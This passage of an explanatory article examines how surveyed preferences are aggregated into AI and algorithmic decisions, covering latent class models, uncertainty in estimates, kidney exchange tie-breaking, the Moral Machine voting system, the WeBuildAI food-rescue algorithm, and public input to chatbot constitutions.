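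Vij and Hess also checked whether errors in the model's parameters could have produced the differences. They repeated the analysis with 100 sets of parameters drawn from the estimated distribution of errors, and nearly all the clear differences remained significant in all or most draws. This check does not correct for misclassification, and their averages use the kind of weighting that shrank the gap to 26 points in the car-owner example. The true differences in attitude are therefore probably larger than the published ones.

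*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* found that attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of it did not predict class membership. This finding also relies on uncorrected membership probabilities, but misclassification is unlikely to explain it, because the estimated effects would be negligible even if doubled.

### Classes that may not be real

Careless respondents can form a class of their own. In Vij and Hess's other survey, 996 Australian employees chose between jobs that differed in pay and in how much they could work from home. One class, 24.6% of the sample, responded to none of the attributes. Its estimated weights imply that members would choose a job paying A$20,000 more a year over an otherwise identical one only 53% of the time, which suggests that they didn't read the questions carefully.

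Vij and Hess attribute this class's indifference to working from home to worries about relationships at work, because its members agreed most strongly with statements about, for example, their supervisor thinking less of them. But they also agreed more than the first class did with every statement about the benefits of working from home. They may have had mixed feelings, or they may have tended to agree with statements regardless of content because they weren't paying attention. Inattention is the more likely explanation for at least some of them, since their choices didn't respond to pay either.

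The 47% of participants whom Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged" in their survey on AI ethics are another candidate, because their weights are all close to zero. The survey's only attention check came before the 11 choices, so it could not detect people who lost interest later. The group's one statistically significant weight, on responsibility, could be due to chance. If all ten weights were really zero, the chance that at least one would look this significant could be as high as about 10%.

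Some members may instead share another class's preferences but choose less consistently. Each of their weights would then be the same fraction of that class's corresponding weight. Their weight on fairness is about a twentieth of the moderates', while their weight on responsibility is about seven tenths. These unequal fractions count against a match with the moderates, but they are very uncertain because the estimates are so close to zero.

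Better survey design could help separate the explanations. Researchers could repeat a question, or ask people to choose between two systems where one offers everything the other does and more. Attentive people with weak preferences should still usually pick the better system, while careless people would pick it about half the time. Analysts can also add a class with all its weights fixed at zero to capture random answers, although sincerely indifferent people would end up in it too.

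How much a doubtful class matters depends on the aggregation rule. In a share-weighted average, the disengaged class has almost no influence because its weights are almost zero. In a majority vote by class, it wins whenever one of the other three classes agrees with it. If designers remove it, the moderates' share rises from 32% to 60%, and they win every vote. Before using a vote by class, a designer therefore has to find out whether people in the disengaged class meant their answers.

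Preferences may also vary smoothly, with no separate groups. When a model divides a smooth range into classes, the number of classes depends partly on the size of the survey. Suppose a fifth Dutch class would raise the log-likelihood by 5. The BIC doubles this to a gain of 10 points, which is less than the penalty of 44 for adding the class, so four classes would have the better BIC. In a survey of ten times as many people with the same preferences, the gain would be 100 points and the penalty 58, so five classes would have the better BIC.

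High membership probabilities do not prove that the groups are separate. With enough answers from one person, the model can assign a high probability to the class that person is closer to, even if their true weights lie between two classes. A more useful check is whether a decision stays the same when the analyst changes the number of classes or uses a mixed logit.

### Carrying the doubt into a decision

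A designer can account for uncertainty in the estimates as Vij and Hess did, by drawing many sets of weights and shares from the estimated distribution of errors and repeating the decision with each set. Another option is to resample the respondents and refit the model each time. Each person's answers have to stay together in the resampling because they are not independent of one another.

The table gives new, approximate results for the first method with the Dutch estimates. The calculations assume that errors in the published estimates are independent and normally distributed. The last row uses the earlier invented pair of policies, one of which prevents three more deaths a year but adds 20 minutes to each working day's driving.

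| Decision | Rule | Choice with published estimates | Draws that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 7 or policy 3 | Share-weighted average | Policy 7 | 6% |
| Policy 7 or policy 3 | Majority vote by class | Policy 7 | 8% |
| Policy 7 or policy 3 | Max-min | Policy 7 | 50% |
| Policy 7 or doing nothing | Share-weighted average | Doing nothing | 10% |
| Invented pair | Share-weighted average | Safer policy | 40% |

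The first two figures would fall to 2% or 3% if errors in the two share parameters were as strongly correlated as sampling error alone would make them. The max-min result is only slightly more likely than not to hold, because it depends on whether 14 financially driven people would lose more from policy 7 than the want-it-all class would from policy 3.

The simplest way to use the draws is to average each option's score over all of them and pick the highest. For the share-weighted average, this changes almost nothing, because the average of many weighted sums is another weighted sum. The system would still choose the safer policy in the invented pair, and the result would not show that the other policy scored higher in 40% of the draws. Averaging does account for the size of possible losses, so it is reasonable when a decision cannot wait.

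A stricter approach lets the system act only when several plausible models agree. The one-class and three-class Dutch models disagreed on only 1.7% of random pairs of policies, so a system that required both to agree would act on the other 98.3%. But comparing only these two models understates the uncertainty, because sampling error alone can cause more disagreement. The standard errors that Martinho and colleagues published for the one-class model imply that two surveys of 99 people from the same population would produce one-class systems that disagree on about 3% of random pairs. A better test would include resampled estimates, the four-class model, and models with different assumptions about scale.

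The system can also refer a decision to people when too many draws reverse the ranking. With a threshold of 20%, the Dutch system would choose policy 7 over policy 3 under the average but refer the invented pair. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Two nearly identical policies may swap places in half of the draws, and nobody would gain from a public debate about them. In the invented pair, the overall scores are also close, but the safer policy would be much worse for the efficient class. People should review a near-tie like this, so the system should check how much each class could lose as well as how often the ranking changes.

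## Systems built from people's stated choices

Designers who have estimated people's weights and chosen an aggregation rule can put the result into an AI system in three places. They can build it into the loss function, so that training penalizes some errors more than others. They can train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the system to score well under that model, as developers of language models do. Or they can train a predictor for accuracy alone and apply people's weights afterwards, in the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

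### Before or after the prediction

Suppose patients think that missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can multiply the penalty for misses by nine during training. If the true probability of disease is q, the predictor then does best to report

9q / (9q + 1 − q)

which is 50% when q is 10%. Alternatively, the developer can train an ordinary predictor, and the hospital can act whenever the probability reaches 10%. If the predictor has learned the same things in both cases, the decisions are identical.

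Gans argues that the predictor will often have learned less in the first case. Developers usually add penalties for complexity, which pull predictions towards the middle, and these penalties do not grow in proportion to the weights on errors. Changing the weights can therefore change which patients the predictor learns to tell apart.

An example with invented numbers, based on a formula from his paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have the disease. A neutral predictor assigns no risk to 71 patients and a 70% risk to the other 29. A predictor with strongly embedded preferences assigns no risk to only 33 and a 30% risk to the other 67. A hospital that acts when the risk reaches 10% would have about 9 false alarms with the neutral predictor and 47 with the other. A hospital that acts at 50% would also have about 9 false alarms with the neutral predictor,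 but with the other it would never act and would miss all 20 cases. Neither hospital can recover the lost distinctions between patients by changing its threshold.

The general theorem requires that embedding preferences reduce the reward in training for telling cases apart. For the most common kind of weighted loss, whether this condition holds depends on how the developer scales the weights. It holds if the penalty for misses stays at 1 and the penalty for false alarms falls to one ninth. It fails if the penalty for misses rises to 9 and the penalty for false alarms stays at 1, even though the ratio is the same, because larger penalties increase the benefit of learning relative to the resources it requires. In that case, embedding could even improve the predictor. Gans also assumes that one of the two predictors is always at least as informative as the other, which need not be true.

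The theorem is therefore narrower than the advice to keep preferences out of training. A simpler reason for the advice is that a hospital can publish a threshold and change it without retraining anything. A chatbot has no single probability to apply a threshold to, so its developers usually build preferences in. Gans argues that this helps when the objective is right and stable, but leaves the system less adaptable to other objectives.

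### Breaking ties for a kidney

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and several countries use algorithms to choose the swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to decide between swaps that would save the same number of people.

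They first asked 100 people online which traits should count. Age came up most often, though the question had given it as an example. Health behaviour, such as drinking, came second, and general health third. Another 289 people then each compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, with no option to decline, which produced 8,092 answers. The researchers fitted one logit model to the pooled answers. In the table, light drinkers had one drink a month before diagnosis and heavy drinkers five a day, and "cancer" means skin cancer in remission. The last column compares each patient's chance of a transplant with their chance under an algorithm that ignores these traits.

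| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score | Chance of a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | Higher |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | Higher |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | Higher |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | Lower |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | Lower |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | Lower |
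| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | Lower |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | Lower |

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions of that size, it picks the one with the highest total score, so it never reduces the number of transplants to favor a patient with a higher score. In 20 simulations of five years each, it matched about 62% of pairs, the same as without the scores. But it matched patients in the top row nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

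Critics of the scores point out that a patient who wins 90% of comparisons is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society. Freedman and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the scores with nearly equal ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, and the results barely changed. The system therefore avoids most of the problem of scale. But if only the order counts, a slight lead in public opinion can decide a tie as firmly as a large one, and the same patients lose every time.

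In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tried to correct this using the same answers. She estimated a mixed logit and randomly drew new weights from it whenever a pair joined the exchange. She used those weights to rank the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. Unpopular patients sometimes came first, and the total number of transplants stayed about the same.

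She measured success by the recipient's average position in the ranking drawn for each donation, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The median was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. This comparison favours random draws, because only that method uses the rankings that determine the result. The better argument for random draws is that they give minority views some influence and leave no type of patient permanently last.

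Freedman and colleagues called their system a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange, which would need medical advice and input from patients, donors and surgeons. Six years later, Dickerson and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original system, still described such dilemmas as a way to study value judgements, not as a basis for clinical policy.

### 1.3 million voters in one formula

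The kidney survey produced one model for everybody. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead estimated a separate model for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each model had weights on 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. In principle, all the models could vote on every dilemma, but a car about to crash has only a split second to decide, so the researchers averaged the weights into a single model beforehand.

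They proved that the voting rule hardly matters if one standard random utility model describes the whole electorate. The option with the highest average utility then wins, or ties for first place, under the Borda count, the Copeland rule, plurality voting and many others. This holds for any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support. But averaging voters into one model is already a choice about how to aggregate their preferences. It treats lasting disagreement between people as random variation around one set of weights, which leaves no minority for the rules to treat differently.

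In tests, the averaged model picked the same option as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging lost little. The tests did not measure whether the individual models were right, and they may not have been, because visitors answered only about 14 questions each, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a simulation with only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter chose the correct winner 84% of the time, and 100 answers per voter raised this to 92%.

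Noothigattu and colleagues suggested replacing the average with a small mixture of models, similar to latent classes, but left this for future work. Most follow-up work has been theoretical. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the proof to other definitions of what makes one option better than another. It also warns that people could gain by lying or by voting several times, both of which are easy to do on an open website. The voting system was a demonstration, and its designers intended a car to use it only when no technical or legal rule settled the matter.

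### A vote on where food goes

The most complete attempt to build a system from stated choices was at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to charities. Its staff matched donations to charities by hand, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with 23 participants (*WeBuildAI*, 2019): three staff members, eight people from charities, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

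Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people completed both and saw how the two differed before picking the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule. For the 14 with complete data, the fitted models predicted 83% of new answers on average, and the handwritten rules 78%.

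For every donation, the 23 models rank all eligible charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, the charities 24%, the drivers 19% and the donors 11%. Each staff member therefore had about eight times as much influence as each donor. Because the groups are based on people's roles rather than their preferences, the system never tested whether, for example, drivers who cared about poverty had more in common with charities than with other drivers.

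The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked charities, with each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Lee and colleagues tested the ranking on 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that got least | 5% | 20% |
| Inequality between charities (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
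| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Picking charities at random lowered inequality to 32, so more equal shares are not hard to achieve. The algorithm's more impressive result is that it also favoured poorer areas without lengthening journeys. But the staff's figures come from real deliveries, while the algorithm's come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face. Some of its choices might have failed in practice because a charity was too busy or no driver volunteered.

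The people who would eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on charity staff to represent them, partly because 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details. Nearly all the participants were white. Most came to trust the organization more, but one driver trusted it less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

It is unclear whether the vote is in use in 2026. Lee and colleagues built it into the organization's software, but a later account of work at 412 Food Rescue, *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, describes an algorithm that deals with the uncertain supply of volunteers. In later research, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reused the models of 18 participants in simulations. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar vote for AI systems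 assembled from many contributors' models, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Public input to chatbots

When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked about written rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles a language model uses to evaluate its own answers during training. Participants proposed short statements and voted on one another's through Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike. Polis identified two groups, which agreed on most statements.

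Polis finds statements with broad support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores 0.18, while one accepted by 60% of each group scores 0.36, regardless of group size. The researchers left out statements without enough support across the groups. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the new constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

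The Collective Constitutional AI exercise estimated subgroups but used them to filter out disagreement. This is a cautious way to write shared rules, but it leaves divisive questions unanswered, and the trained model still has to respond when a user asks one.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from around the world compared chatbot answers to contentious questions. OpenAI then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff used the pooled preferences as evidence in deciding whether to change the document, and adopted some changes but not others.

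Neither exercise gave the public any lasting authority. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) writes that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models or its equivalents at other companies. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would receive three months of briefings and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council but would then lose access to federal contracts.

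Approving three constitutions instead of one would leave room for different values if the council used a suitable voting rule. If every member cast three votes and the top three constitutions won, a bloc of 51 members could choose all three. A proportional rule would let a large minority choose one of them.

### Are choices the right target?

These projects treat people's choices, or their votes on statements, as what an AI system should satisfy. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing in part that preferences can be incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to decide whether a kidney should go to a young heavy drinker or an older light drinker. If they were indifferent, any small advantage, such as an extra month of life for the younger patient, would settle the matter. Often it does not, because the person lacks the common scale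 for weighing age against drinking that a logit model assumes everyone has.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of how researchers ask about them. One driver in the food study at first favoured large charities in some answers and small ones in others, but concluded after writing down a rule that size should not matter. A staff member's answers to the comparisons put travel time first, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She eventually picked the model based on her comparisons, but the designers would have had a different objective if they had asked her only for a rule.

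Finally, people can state the same preference while holding different values. Two people may both give the kidney to the lighter drinker, one because she thinks the heavier drinker is to blame for his illness, and the other because she expects the transplant to last longer. New medical evidence could change the second person's mind but not the first's. Their survey answers are identical, so a system trained on those answers would treat the two people alike.

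Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected could negotiate and accept. Written rules are a natural way to express such standards and are easier to inspect than a set of weights. One participant in the food study, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his handwritten rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions. Deliberation can also correct mistakes that a survey would record as preferences. A panel that had heard from a surgeon would know how much a past skin cancer affects a patient's prospects, while most of the online participants in the kidney survey were probably guessing.

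This is a strong case against treating estimated weights as final, but rules and deliberation also have to deal with disagreement. Everyone in the food study thought that both distance and need should count, so they could easily have agreed on a statement of principles. But the staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. A rule that merely listed the agreed principles would have left the balance to whichever dispatcher was on duty. Similarly, a constitution that asks a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless does not specify how much help to give up for a small reduction in risk, and training settles that balance even if the drafters never discussed it.

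A deliberating group can narrow such differences, but if some remain, it still needs a vote, a veto or someone with authority to decide. Organizers also have to choose who takes part, and a summary of the discussion can favour one side. More generally, according to Stanford's teaching materials, designers cannot avoid choosing whose preferences count, but they can decide whether to make that choice consciously.

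People's choices can help test rules, whether or not an AI system should aim to match those choices. Participants in the food study wrote a rule, tried it on new cases, and revised it when they disliked the result. Drafters of a constitution could do the same with cases where two of its principles conflict. If they also asked each respondent about several of these cases, they could estimate which groups' choices the finished rules would repeatedly contradict.
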